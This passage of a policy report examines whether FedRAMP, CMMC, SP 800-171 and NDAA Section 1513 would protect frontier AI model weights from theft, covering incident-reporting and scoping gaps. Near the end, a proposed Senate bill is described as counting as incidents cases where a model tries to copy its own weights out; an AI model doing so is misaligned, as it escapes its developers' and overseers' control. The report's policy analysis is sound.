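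Because of the flaw, a system that looked irrelevant to agencies could be used to open their mailboxes. A lab that leaves its research network out of the accreditation's scope similarly assumes that nothing on that network can reach the government service. That assumption could be wrong for reasons that neither the lab nor its assessor has noticed.

### What the Board recommended

The Board found that federal compliance requirements did not consistently demand sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. So a provider could have met its requirements and still been vulnerable to this kind of attack. The Board's main recommendations for FedRAMP and NIST were:

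- FedRAMP should set a threshold for periodically re-examining older authorizations, with priority for widely used or especially valuable services.
- FedRAMP should be able to convene government experts for special reviews of a service after high-impact events, and should set up a technical advisory group.
- FedRAMP should strengthen its logging requirements and make providers give customers the logs at no extra cost.
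- NIST should update the SP 800-53 catalogue to deal better with attacks on cloud identity systems, and keep adjusting its baselines as threats change.

There seems to be no public tally of which recommendations the government adopted. NIST left the baselines unchanged when it updated the catalogue in August 2025, so the last recommendation was at best partly fulfilled by then. Under its 2026 definitions, FedRAMP can issue a new report on a certified service at any time, for example as part of corrective action. This allows something like a special review, but it isn't the expert panel the Board had in mind. Microsoft had stopped charging extra for detailed logs by the time the Board reported.

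### What providers owe after the first assessment

Most certified services have been following monitoring rules that FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) collected from ten earlier documents. The 2026 rules replace them in stages. The table compares the main duties under the old and new rules, using the Class D requirements where the new rules vary by class.

| Duty | Older Rev5 rules | 2026 rules |
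|---|---|---|
| Looking for weaknesses | Monthly scans of operating systems, web applications and databases | Daily checks of samples and weekly checks of anything likely to drift from its intended settings (both recommended) |
| Repairing them | Typically 30 days for high-risk flaws | From 12 hours to 192 days, depending on severity and exposure (recommended) |
| Listing open weaknesses | A monthly list with a separate entry for each, plus an inventory of systems | A monthly report, which must mark as "accepted" anything the provider won't have dealt with in 192 days |
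| Announcing changes | 30 days' notice of any significant change | No notice of routine changes, notice afterwards of moderate ones, and 30 business days' notice of major ones |
| Periodic reports | Monthly files for agencies to review | A quarterly report and a meeting with agencies, as well as the monthly report |
| Independent assessment | Every year | Every year |

The 30-day repair figure comes from RegScale, a compliance software company, and the details of the change notices come from Davis Wright Tremaine. For a moderate change, which FedRAMP calls "adaptive", the provider must tell agencies within ten business days of finishing it. A major or "transformative" change requires four notices, two before the work starts and two after it ends.

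The rules for finding and repairing weaknesses become mandatory first. FedRAMP (2026) called the old monthly scans "insufficient" and gave every certified service until December 7, 2026, to follow the new rules. It said it would revoke the certification of any provider still not following them after March 7, 2027. The quarterly reports start later, and some existing Rev5 providers have until October 2027 to begin them.

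Compliance with FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) is mandatory, but its repair times are targets that providers "should" meet, not requirements that they "must" meet. Providers can also comply by reducing a weakness's severity instead of removing it, which is sensible when a full repair would take the service offline. The published times are therefore not firm deadlines for a complete fix.

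### Which of these could have caught the intrusion?

The old monthly scans would almost certainly have missed the flaw, because scanners mostly look for publicly catalogued flaws in common software, and this one was an unknown mistake in how Microsoft's own services checked tokens. FedRAMP acknowledges that its earlier guidance concentrated on catalogued flaws and did not address other kinds of weakness.

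The list of open weaknesses had a better chance of revealing the old signing key, at least under the new rules. FedRAMP now counts weak credentials and gaps in a provider's own safeguards as vulnerabilities, so a signing key past its planned retirement date should qualify, as should a key replacement process that had stopped. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the provider to explain to agencies why it has accepted a weakness. If these rules had applied when Microsoft missed its March 2021 deadline for retiring the key, agencies might have read about it by that autumn, more than a year and a half before the intrusion. But this works only if the provider treats the signing system as part of the government service and admits that the old key is a weakness.

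A change notice could have helped earlier, when Microsoft put the two sets of keys in one place. An outside expert reviewing the plan might have asked what would stop a consumer key from opening a government account. But providers classify their own changes, and Microsoft would probably have treated this one as a customer convenience that didn't need in-depth review. Agencies would then have heard about it only after it was finished.

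The annual assessment could have found the old key if the assessor had asked for the age of every key the service trusted. But the Board found gaps in the requirements, so an assessor might not have treated an old key as a failure. Quarterly reports are too infrequent to stop a six-week theft.

The State Department detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which is an encouraging sign of what a skilled customer can do with good logs. However, an agency can see unusual access to its own mailboxes but normally has no log of who reads a lab's model files, so the lab would have to notice a theft of its weights itself.

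### How well agencies do their part

Perhaps few agencies are as watchful as the State Department was in 2023. For its June 2026 review, GAO examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies: State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA). It asked the agencies for evidence of three practices: continuous monitoring, incident planning, and agreements specifying what the provider must deliver.

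| Practice | Systems where the agency did it fully |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 3 of 8 |
| Incident response and recovery procedures | 3 of 8 |
| Service agreements with measurable, enforceable terms | 5 of 8 |

Transportation carried out all the monitoring duties for both of its systems. State did so for one, but couldn't show that it had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for the other. VA reviewed its providers' reports but gave GAO no evidence that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either system, although its own policy requires this. SBA had a monitoring plan for one of its systems but didn't show that it had carried out the plan.

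GAO assessed the agencies on their documents, so some may have done more than they could prove. State and VA said reorganizations or migrations were under way. The sample was small, but GAO had found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023. Nine of its 35 recommendations from that review were still not fully implemented in April 2026. GAO made 12 more recommendations in the new review. VA agreed with those addressed to it, State neither agreed nor disagreed, and SBA did not comment.

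The 2026 rules depend heavily on agencies reading what providers send. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires agencies to review every quarterly report and providers to give them a way to ask questions about it. An agency that follows this rule could ask a lab about its weights each quarter. GAO's findings suggest some agencies will struggle to read the reports at all.

### When a provider must report an incident

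The government is more likely to learn of a theft of weights from incident reports than from any other part of monitoring. Under FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, the provider first decides whether an incident is reportable, which depends on its effects on federal customer data. If it is, the provider estimates how severely it will affect agencies, on a scale from N1 to N5, and sends an initial report to FedRAMP and the affected agencies.

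| Class | Initial report for N3 to N5 | Initial report for N1 and N2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day |
| C | 1 hour | 24 hours for N2, 1 business day for N1 |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour |

The old deadline was one hour for all incidents. The 15-minute deadline is shorter, but it starts only when the provider has finished evaluating the incident. FedRAMP requires the provider to do this "promptly" and sets no time limit. In 2023 Microsoft was reluctant to share details with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, until it was more certain of the cause. A similarly reluctant provider could spend days evaluating an incident and still meet the 15-minute deadline, although FedRAMP could object that the evaluation was not prompt.

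FedRAMP narrowed the definition to likely effects because it believed providers had often underreported incidents under the old rules, which were too broad and unclear, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026). FedRAMP has also taken on a duty to check on providers that report nothing. Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* notes that the old procedures contained no such duty. A provider that is found not to know the rules gets three months to set up proper procedures, and could eventually lose its certification.

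### A theft from the training cluster

In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service copies an unreleased model from a lab's training cluster. The lab also sells a Class D chat service to agencies, but the cluster has never held agency data and has no connection to that service.

The theft is clearly an incident under the definition FedRAMP takes from federal law, which includes any unlawful act that jeopardizes the confidentiality of information. The lab should therefore evaluate whether the theft is reportable. It could reasonably conclude that it isn't, because no agency's data is affected or likely to be. The process would then end, and the lab would have no duty to tell FedRAMP what it decided.

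The lab must still send agencies its next quarterly report, which has to list any reportable incidents or state that none occurred. It could truthfully state that no reportable incident had occurred, even though a foreign government had stolen its most valuable model a few weeks earlier.

The lab would, however, have to report the theft if it had fine-tuned the stolen model on agency documents that a thief could probably extract from the weights. It would also have to report if the intruders had taken passwords likely to give them access to the chat service, or had tampered with a model that agencies were about to use.

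### A theft from a certified inference server

Suppose the intruders take over a server that runs the model for agencies and copy the weights from its memory. That memory also holds the prompts and documents that agency employees are sending. The intruders could probably read these too, so the lab should report the incident even if they wanted only the weights.

If the lab doesn't promptly estimate the severity, it must assume N5, the highest rating. It would then have to send FedRAMP and the affected agencies a first report within 15 minutes, updates at least every three hours, and a final report within three hours of recovery. FedRAMP requires the lab to describe the incident, its effect on agencies, and the kinds of agency data involved, and later to give the root cause. It doesn't specifically ask whether the thieves took the lab's own property. An honest description would probably mention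 the weights, but a lab could write a fairly complete report about the prompts and say little about the model.

The case is harder if the thief is an engineer whose job includes reading the model files. Suppose the engineer copies them from the server's disk, and reliable logs show that nobody opened any agency data. The lab could then decide that the theft isn't reportable, even though it happened on a certified machine. If the logs were missing, as they were for much of the Exchange Online intrusion, the lab would have to judge what was "likely" with little evidence. Reporting would be safer, but the lab would have an obvious reason not to report.

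Most of these cases would be covered if US cloud providers followed the Board's recommendation to tell the government about every suspected state-backed attack on their infrastructure or corporate systems, "even in the absence of a regulatory obligation to report." That includes attacks on the training cluster, since the recommendation applies to any suspected state-backed attacker, regardless of whose data the attacker takes. The Board also asked CISA and the White House budget office to consider making such reports a contractual duty. FedRAMP's incident rules don't require them, but FedRAMP notes that an agency's own contract may oblige a provider to protect more than federal customer data. An agency could use that contract to require a lab to report any theft of its weights, wherever it happened.

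## CMMC and SP 800-171: assessments of a company's own network

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) assesses the networks on which a contractor's staff write code and read email. An assessment could therefore include the research machines that FedRAMP mostly leaves out, but a lab can usually exclude them.

### The three levels

Since 2016, the Department of Defense has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently meeting them. The department created CMMC the next year to check whether they were, and simplified the program in 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

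| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the network | Federal contract information | CUI | Critical CUI |
| Requirements | 15 basic ones | 110, from SP 800-171 | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 |
| Who assesses, as planned | The contractor, every year | The contractor or an outside firm, every three years | A government team, every three years |
| Who assesses since July 2026 | The contractor | The contractor | Nobody, while the requirement is suspended |

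Federal contract information is a broad category of unpublished material that a company receives or produces under a government contract. Under the original plan for Level 2, a contractor could assess itself only if its CUI was unrelated to defense. Otherwise, it had to hire an outside firm to do the assessment.

A company official must affirm every year that the company still complies. Under the contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025), a company can't win a contract that requires a CMMC level unless it has a current result in the department's database. A Level 2 contractor can hold a conditional status while some requirements are unmet, but it must meet them within 180 days.

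### What the requirements would do for weights

SP 800-171 is in one respect better suited to preventing weight theft than FedRAMP's rules are, because NIST wrote it to protect the confidentiality of information, which a lab loses when someone copies its weights. NIST started from the Moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and removed controls that mainly serve other goals, such as keeping a system available.

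Many of the 110 requirements would help if a lab applied them to its weights. They include limiting access to authorized users, screening people before giving them access, blocking network traffic by default, and controlling removable storage. RAND includes these measures in SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but adds others specific to weights. SP 800-171 doesn't limit the volume of data that can leave or require a second person to approve an export.

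Level 3 adds 24 of the 35 requirements in the original SP 800-172. Contractors must let staff connect only from devices the organization owns or issues, not personal laptops. They must also hunt for hidden intruders and protect their systems when damaging information emerges about someone with access. These measures would be valuable against spies and disgruntled researchers. However, the department left out the requirement for dual authorization, so even a Level 3 contractor could let one person export a sensitive file alone.

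### A rollout that stopped at self-assessment

Contracts began to require self-assessments on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments were due a year later, but the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended them on July 13, 2026. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) blames the program's "prohibitive compliance costs," which it says were driving innovative companies out of defense work.

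The suspension also applies to the government team's Level 3 assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026). *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, reports that contracting officers must remove these requirements from solicitations and contracts that already include them. Until the department decides what to do next, it will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments."

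The practical case for the pause was that the department has about 200,000 contractors, and by December 2025 the program had authorized only 92 firms to assess them. Many contractors never handle CUI and wouldn't need an outside assessment, but *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) reports that industry executives still said there were far too few assessors.

The people who objected most strongly had an interest in the outcome. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the assessors, told the department that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification." Eric Rockwell, who runs an assessment firm, told Alspach that when contractors graded themselves, "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score." He is surely exaggerating, but the 2019 audit supports his general point.

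The Department of War's *About CMMC* describes the program as paused in Phase 1, when contracts may require only self-assessments. A task force spent the late summer reviewing the program. It had more than 1,100 responses to read, over half of them in favor of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department had asked, among other things, which SP 800-171 requirements reduce risk the most. By late October, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

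An AI lab that reports a CMMC Level 2 status may well have assessed itself. The full name of the status is "Level 2 (Self)" if the company did the assessment and "Level 2 (C3PAO)" if an outside firm did.

### How a lab can leave its weights out

CMMC covers the systems that process, store or transmit the protected information, and the systems that protect them. NIST lets a company limit the scope by putting all of its CUI on a separate network, often called an enclave. This is usually good security, because fewer people and machines can reach the government's documents. It is also much cheaper than bringing the whole company up to the standard.

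Suppose a lab with 2,000 employees wins a contract to adapt a model for military logistics. It gives 40 employees access to an enclave where it keeps every sensitive document. An assessor would examine the enclave, the login system that controls access to it, and perhaps the security team's monitoring tools. The lab could meet all 110 requirements while the other 1,960 employees worked on a network that met far fewer.

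Under the program's rules, an ordinary laptop can stay out of scope even if an employee uses it to view the enclave through a remote desktop. It must be set up so that only keystrokes, mouse movements and screen images pass between it and the enclave. The same laptop could hold a complete copy of an unreleased model, and the assessor would have no reason to look for it.

Model weights don't in themselves bring a machine into scope, because CUI covers only information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. GAO notes that CUI excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from the government or from work done for the government. A general-purpose model that a lab trained for commercial customers fits this exclusion, however valuable it is.

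Weights could still come into scope in a few ways:

- The lab runs a copy of the model inside the enclave to work on government documents. That copy benefits from the enclave's protections, although the lab's other copies don't.
- It fine-tunes a model on CUI. The machines that do the training are in scope because they process the documents. The resulting weights may reveal some of what was in them, so a cautious lab would treat the weights as CUI too.
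- The department pays for a new model and designates its weights as CUI under an existing law or policy.

The lab might not know which of its information the department considers CUI. Contractors complained to the task force that the department marks CUI inconsistently, and a model fine-tuned on both marked and unmarked documents would be particularly hard to classify.

A lab could have its whole corporate network assessed rather than building an enclave. This would be much better evidence about how well it protects its weights, particularly if the network included the research machines. But outsiders can't easily tell which approach a lab chose. Contractors enter their results in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, which isn't open to the public, so journalists and commercial customers have to rely on what the lab announces.

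### Anthropic's attestation letter

Anthropic has instead applied SP 800-171 to a product, Claude Enterprise, its commercial service for organizations. In a 2026 letter, a third party attests that the service complies with Revision 3 of the standard. Claude Enterprise customers can see the letter under a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic described the letter more strongly in July than in November. In July, it wrote on a help page for public-sector customers that, "per our third-party NIST attestation," Claude Enterprise met the compliance requirements for CUI. By November, it was telling customers that the letter is "not a government authorization or a CMMC certification" and that they must decide for themselves whether it is suitable. The November wording is more accurate, because NIST publishes SP 800-171 but doesn't certify anyone against it.

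The letter could not substitute for a CMMC certification anyway, because CMMC still uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which NIST replaced with Revision 3 in May 2024. Revision 3 has 97 requirements instead of 110, adds a family on supply chain risk, and leaves many values for an organization to fill in. The department also expects cloud services that hold defense contractors' CUI to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Claude Enterprise has no FedRAMP certification yet.

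The letter's one advantage as evidence about weights is that it concerns a service Anthropic runs itself, which its partners' FedRAMP certifications don't cover. An assessment of the systems that handle customers' documents should include the inference servers and the weights on them. The letter may therefore reflect an outside review of systems that hold some of Anthropic's commercial copies of Claude.

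Whether it does depends on details missing from Anthropic's public description, including who the assessor was, which systems they examined, and whether they tested the safeguards or mostly read about them. A customer who obtains the letter should check its scope first, because if the assessor examined only the service, the letter is no evidence about the research machines.

Other labs may have similar letters or CMMC results. Neither is listed in a public register like FedRAMP's Marketplace, so a lab that hasn't announced one may still have one.

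### Who checks the assessors

The independence rules for CMMC assessors resemble FedRAMP's. In both programs, a company chooses and pays its own assessor. CMMC bars people from assessing a company they helped prepare within the previous three years, compared with two years under FedRAMP. CMMC assessors must also follow a code of conduct that forbids even the appearance of a conflict of interest and requires them to report complete results. The department's cost estimates ranged from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment, far less than a FedRAMP assessment can cost.

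CMMC is stricter in two ways. An assessment firm's own network must pass a Level 2 assessment, which the government team that handles Level 3 carries out. At Level 3, the contractor doesn't hire the assessors, which removes the worry that they will try to please a client.

But at Level 2, CMMC relies more heavily than FedRAMP on the assessment firm's judgment. A FedRAMP assessor's report goes to FedRAMP and to agencies, whose reviewers can challenge it, as they did with Microsoft's GCC High. A CMMC assessment firm issues the certificate itself, so if it is too lenient, there may be no later reviewer to notice.

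The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how these firms are authorized. The auditors sampled 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of them, and its chief executive suggested that the documents might have been lost in a move to a new computer system. The auditors noted that without a signed copy, the Cyber AB couldn't enforce the code by withdrawing a firm's authorization.

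For four firms, the Cyber AB hadn't verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified. To confirm that key staff worked at a firm, it asked for their business email addresses and checked that they matched the firm's usual format, so a former employee whose account was still open would have passed.

The auditors also watched the government team assess three candidate firms and concluded that two should have failed. One had only two employees and hadn't set a period after which it would disable inactive accounts. The government's assessors thought the firm met the intent of the requirement, which is reasonable for a two-person company. The auditors applied the rules as written, under which a single unmet requirement means failure.

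These findings are mostly about paperwork, and none shows that an assessor passed an insecure contractor. The auditors also didn't pick the firms at random. Still, it is worrying that the department had no process for checking the Cyber AB's work and didn't plan to create one. The department agreed with only some of the ten recommendations. One called for verifying every quality control lead and suspending firms whose leads weren't certified, and DoD OIG still listed it as open in April 2026.

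### What a false statement can cost

Self-assessment is weaker than an outside check, but a company that misreports its results takes a legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by not checking whether its statements are true. Employees who know about the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

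The Justice Department has used the law against several contractors over cybersecurity:

| Contractor | Settlement | What the case concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million, July 2022 | Misrepresenting its compliance with security requirements |
| Penn State | $1.25 million, October 2024 | Missing safeguards under 15 defense and NASA contracts |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | Reporting a score far above its real one |
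| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | An internal development system without required safeguards |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | Missing safeguards in a lab, and a score for a campus-wide system that didn't exist |

Most of these cases ended without a court deciding whether the allegations were true, but MORSECORP admitted the central facts. The department scores compliance with SP 800-171 on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022, its consultant told it that the true score was −142. The company didn't correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

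The Raytheon case is the closest to a lab's situation because it concerned an internal development system, not a product. But the government had a claim only because Raytheon used the system for work on defense contracts.

Individuals can also face criminal charges. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced an indictment charging the former Accenture employee accused of misleading agencies and assessors with wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing a federal audit. Prosecutors allege that she also told colleagues to hide the cloud platform's shortcomings during demonstrations. The charges concern FedRAMP and the defense Impact Levels rather than CMMC. She was contesting them when ProPublica described the case in 2026.

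The law firm Jenner & Block warned in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) that this enforcement risk remains despite the pause in outside assessments. Atul Bhagat, who runs an IT services company, told Alspach the pause was "a liability shift," since contractors assess themselves again but are "still on the hook."

### Is a risky statement better than a promise?

For the systems it covers, a self-assessment that could lead to a False Claims Act case is better evidence than a voluntary promise. The company has to address 110 specific requirements, and a named official has to affirm the result. A security engineer who knows the score is false also has a financial reason to report it. A lab that publicly says it takes security seriously faces much less legal risk, although customers or investors might sue if that were a lie.

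The threat of liability doesn't guarantee that a contractor meets the requirements. MORSECORP's false score stood for nearly two and a half years. The settlements are also small for a large company, and some firms may expect not to be caught. A contractor that honestly misreads a requirement might owe nothing, even though its network would be as exposed as if it had lied.

For model weights, the scope of an assessment matters more than the penalty for reporting a false score. The lab with the 40-person enclave could truthfully report a perfect score that doesn't cover its training cluster, and a theft from the cluster wouldn't make the score false. Legal risk may even lead companies to narrow the scope, since their lawyers will want them to vouch for as few machines as possible.

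Anthropic's voluntary description of its own security, including the rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, is a weaker legal commitment, but it concerns the weights directly. Someone worried about theft could reasonably learn more from it than from a legally binding score for a few dozen laptops that have never held a model.

A government buyer could write a contract that requires a lab to protect every copy of its weights and makes payment depend on that protection. A knowingly false statement about the research machines could then become a false claim. Neither CMMC nor SP 800-171 creates a duty to protect every copy of a commercial model's weights, though in Section 1513 of the 2026 defense law, Congress has told the department to extend its contractor rules to AI.

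## Section 1513: the law extending defense contractor rules to model weights

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy for the Defense Department. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the department to write security rules for its AI contractors and lists model weights among the things they must protect. Such rules could stop a lab from leaving its weights out of a CMMC assessment. Nearly a year later, the department still doesn't seem to have published a draft.

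### What Congress asked for

The department must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for "covered" AI, and then change its contracting rules to require companies to follow it. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines covered AI as any AI system the department acquires, plus all the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software that tests whether the model is trustworthy.

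The framework must address theft and accidental exposure, tampering, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts and insider threats. It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The item on insiders covers only risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense," which doesn't include a lab's researchers. The list isn't exhaustive, so the department could still add them.

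Section 1513 differs most from FedRAMP in how it decides how much security is required. FedRAMP's levels depend on the harm to an agency if its information is compromised. Section 1513 requires security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of someone stealing or tampering with the AI itself. A service rated Low under FedRAMP could therefore run on a model that belongs in the department's strictest tier.

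Congress wanted that tier for the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the most capable attackers. Their protection should be "similar to the protection offered by national security systems," a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding forces. The word "similar" gives the department a lot of discretion, but if it applied the standard literally to a lab's research cluster, researchers might need background investigations and have to work in a closed facility, much like the staff of an Impact Level 6 cloud.

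Wherever feasible, the department must draw on NIST's 800 series, which includes SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, and build on existing programs such as CMMC. It must fit the requirements to what each company does, so a firm that only stores weights could have different duties from one that trains models. It must also weigh the requirements' security benefits against how much they would slow AI development.

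### Which copies of the weights would it cover?

The rules would bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract or other agreement with the department. Several large developers have such agreements. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS, to put their AI on classified networks.

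It is less clear which of a company's systems the rules would reach. The department could read the law in at least two ways.

| Weights | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that serves the department | Covered | Covered |
| Copies of the same model that serve commercial customers | Not covered | Covered |
| Research copies and backups of that model | Not covered | Covered |
| Training cluster | Covered only if it trains a model under a defense contract | Covered if it trained a model the department acquired |
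| Copy at a cloud host with a defense contract | Covered, but only the host has duties | Covered, and the developer has duties too if it has its own defense agreement |
| Unreleased models | Not covered | Mostly not covered |

The narrow reading has some support in the text. Congress described the framework's purpose as reducing risks to the department from its use of AI, and asked for "narrowly tailored" requirements. A lab that finished training a model before it signed a defense contract could argue that it didn't develop the model "under" that contract. It might also argue that an agency that pays for access to a model hasn't acquired the model.

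The broad reading fits the definition better. Labs don't normally hand over training data or the details of their algorithms when they sell access to a model, so Congress would have had little reason to include these in the definition if it cared only about what the department receives. The instruction to match security to the risk of theft also supports the broad reading, since a thief gets the same model from a research machine as from a government server. But the department will write the rules, and the narrow reading would be much cheaper to apply.

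The rules are harder to apply to developers that sell through a cloud host. When the department uses a model on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon stores and hosts the weights, so the rules would bind Amazon, but the developer may have a contract only with Amazon. The department could require Amazon to pass the terms on to the developer, though Section 1513 doesn't explicitly require it to do so. OpenAI's position is simpler because it sells through Amazon but also has its own agreement with the department.

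Under either reading, the law mostly excludes unreleased models, since the department hasn't acquired them. It may cover an internal model that a lab uses to test one it sells to the department, because the definition includes evaluation software. It might also cover an internal model that produces training data for the one on sale. Otherwise, Section 1513 wouldn't protect a lab's newest and most valuable weights until the department bought them. The law also doesn't cover developers the department won't buy from, which currently include Anthropic.

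### How the department treats models now

The department's current guidance treats a model as one component of a larger system. In its AI cybersecurity tailoring guide, DoD (2025) explains that "AI models do not need an ATO," although the infrastructure that hosts them does.

The model goes through a lighter process called Assess Only. The team responsible for the model collects evidence such as where it came from, what software it contains, and its results in security scans and tests, then adds this evidence to the host system's security package. Putting a new model on an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization, although the official in charge can insist on one. This process is a sensible way to find out whether a model would endanger the department's system, but it provides much less evidence about how well the developer protects the weights.

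The guide lists theft, model extraction and an attacker gaining full access to a model among the threats to AI systems. Some of its suggested controls for developing models go beyond FedRAMP's, including tainting and the provenance controls SR-4 and SR-4(3), which FedRAMP leaves out of every class. The guide also calls for teams to destroy a model's weights when they retire a system.

However, the development list omits SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration. It includes a form of dual authorization in which two people must approve changes to a system, but one person could still copy the weights out. The controls are also suggestions, and each part of the department decides which to apply. The guide covers AI systems operated by the department or on its behalf, which would exclude a lab's commercial training cluster.

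### What has happened since the law passed

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out, but it required an update on Section 1513 by June 16, 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department until the same day to adopt a policy on AI security, covering threats such as tampering and model extraction. A report on the department's own AI security practices was due on August 31.

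There seems to be no public record of whether the department met any of these dates. The update and the report go to congressional committees, and the department doesn't have to publish them, so the lack of public copies is weak evidence that it missed the deadlines. In any case, a lab can't yet claim to comply with Section 1513, because no requirements exist.

The department has weakened CMMC, the program it is supposed to build on, by suspending outside assessments in July 2026. If it extended CMMC to model weights today, labs would mostly assess themselves. *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) links the suspension to worries about the burden on small contractors, which is a poor reason to exempt a frontier lab. But Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that contractors' trouble meeting the existing standards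 was probably part of the motive. If so, a stricter tier will be hard to introduce. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard.

The next defense bill could push the department to adopt AI systems faster. A May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's platforms within 30 days of their public release, partly by reusing earlier authorizations and inherited controls. The draft keeps the Section 1513 framework and requires the faster process to be consistent with it. Thirty days is enough time to check a model's paperwork and run some tests, but probably not to examine how its developer protects every copy.

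The same draft would create a program for reporting AI incidents. It defines an incident as an AI system causing harm, breaking its limits or performing badly, so theft of the weights wouldn't normally count. The final law may differ. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only reached the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

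### Can defense contracts protect weights?

The main advantage of this approach is that CMMC already has assessors and ties their results to contract awards. The department would need to write new requirements and retrain assessors somewhat, which should be easier than setting up a new inspectorate.

The department is also a large customer, and Crowell & Moring expects its contract terms to affect security standards well beyond defense. That seems plausible under the broad reading, because a lab would have to protect every copy of a model, including those the department doesn't use. Under the narrow reading, the lab could build a separate, well-guarded installation for the department and change nothing else.

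Contract rules also carry legal penalties. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* predicts that, as happened with other defense contractors under CMMC, some AI contractors will reach legal settlements and those that prepare early will gain a competitive advantage. The penalties would help protect a lab's research machines only if the new rules covered those machines.

One objection is that CMMC's requirements are designed for documents. Many employees need to open and send documents, so SP 800-171 concentrates on who may do so. Far fewer people need to move a complete set of weights, so a lab could cap how much data leaves the place where it stores them, but SP 800-171 doesn't require this. Congress made such a cap less likely by asking for extra requirements that suit all of the department's software where feasible, though it allowed some specific to highly capable AI.

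The scope of the assessment would also have to change, because new AI requirements would do little to protect model weights if a lab could still limit the assessment to a small enclave.

The slow pace of rulemaking is a more serious problem. CMMC grew out of a provision in the defense act for fiscal 2020, and contracts began to require it in November 2025, almost six years later. At that pace, rules under Section 1513 would arrive in late 2031. Labs release new models every few months, so the weights that worried Congress in 2025 would be obsolete by then.

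Developers could also decide that defense work isn't worth the trouble. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warned that another proposed contract condition, a limit on share buybacks, could force companies out of the defense market. Expensive security rules might do the same. The 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each, about what Google reportedly spent to train Gemini Ultra, and bringing a whole research network up to the standard of a national security system could be very costly. A lab that left would have no duties under Section 1513. Eight companies signed agreements after the law passed, but they haven't yet seen the rules.

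Two Senate bills would require less of developers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one of them, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), in June. Its definition of an incident includes theft of model weights, attempted theft, and cases in which a model tries to copy its own weights out.

According to Vincent, the second bill, from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, would apply mainly to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department who has access to their model weights and certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. For the largest defense contractors, this reporting requirement could cover the thefts from training clusters that FedRAMP's incident rules miss, if the final rules included models the department hadn't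 bought.

Neither bill is law. A reporting requirement wouldn't prevent theft, but it would cost a lab far less than rebuilding its research network. The department would have 180 days to write the regulations.

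## RAND's proposed federal authorization for AI developers

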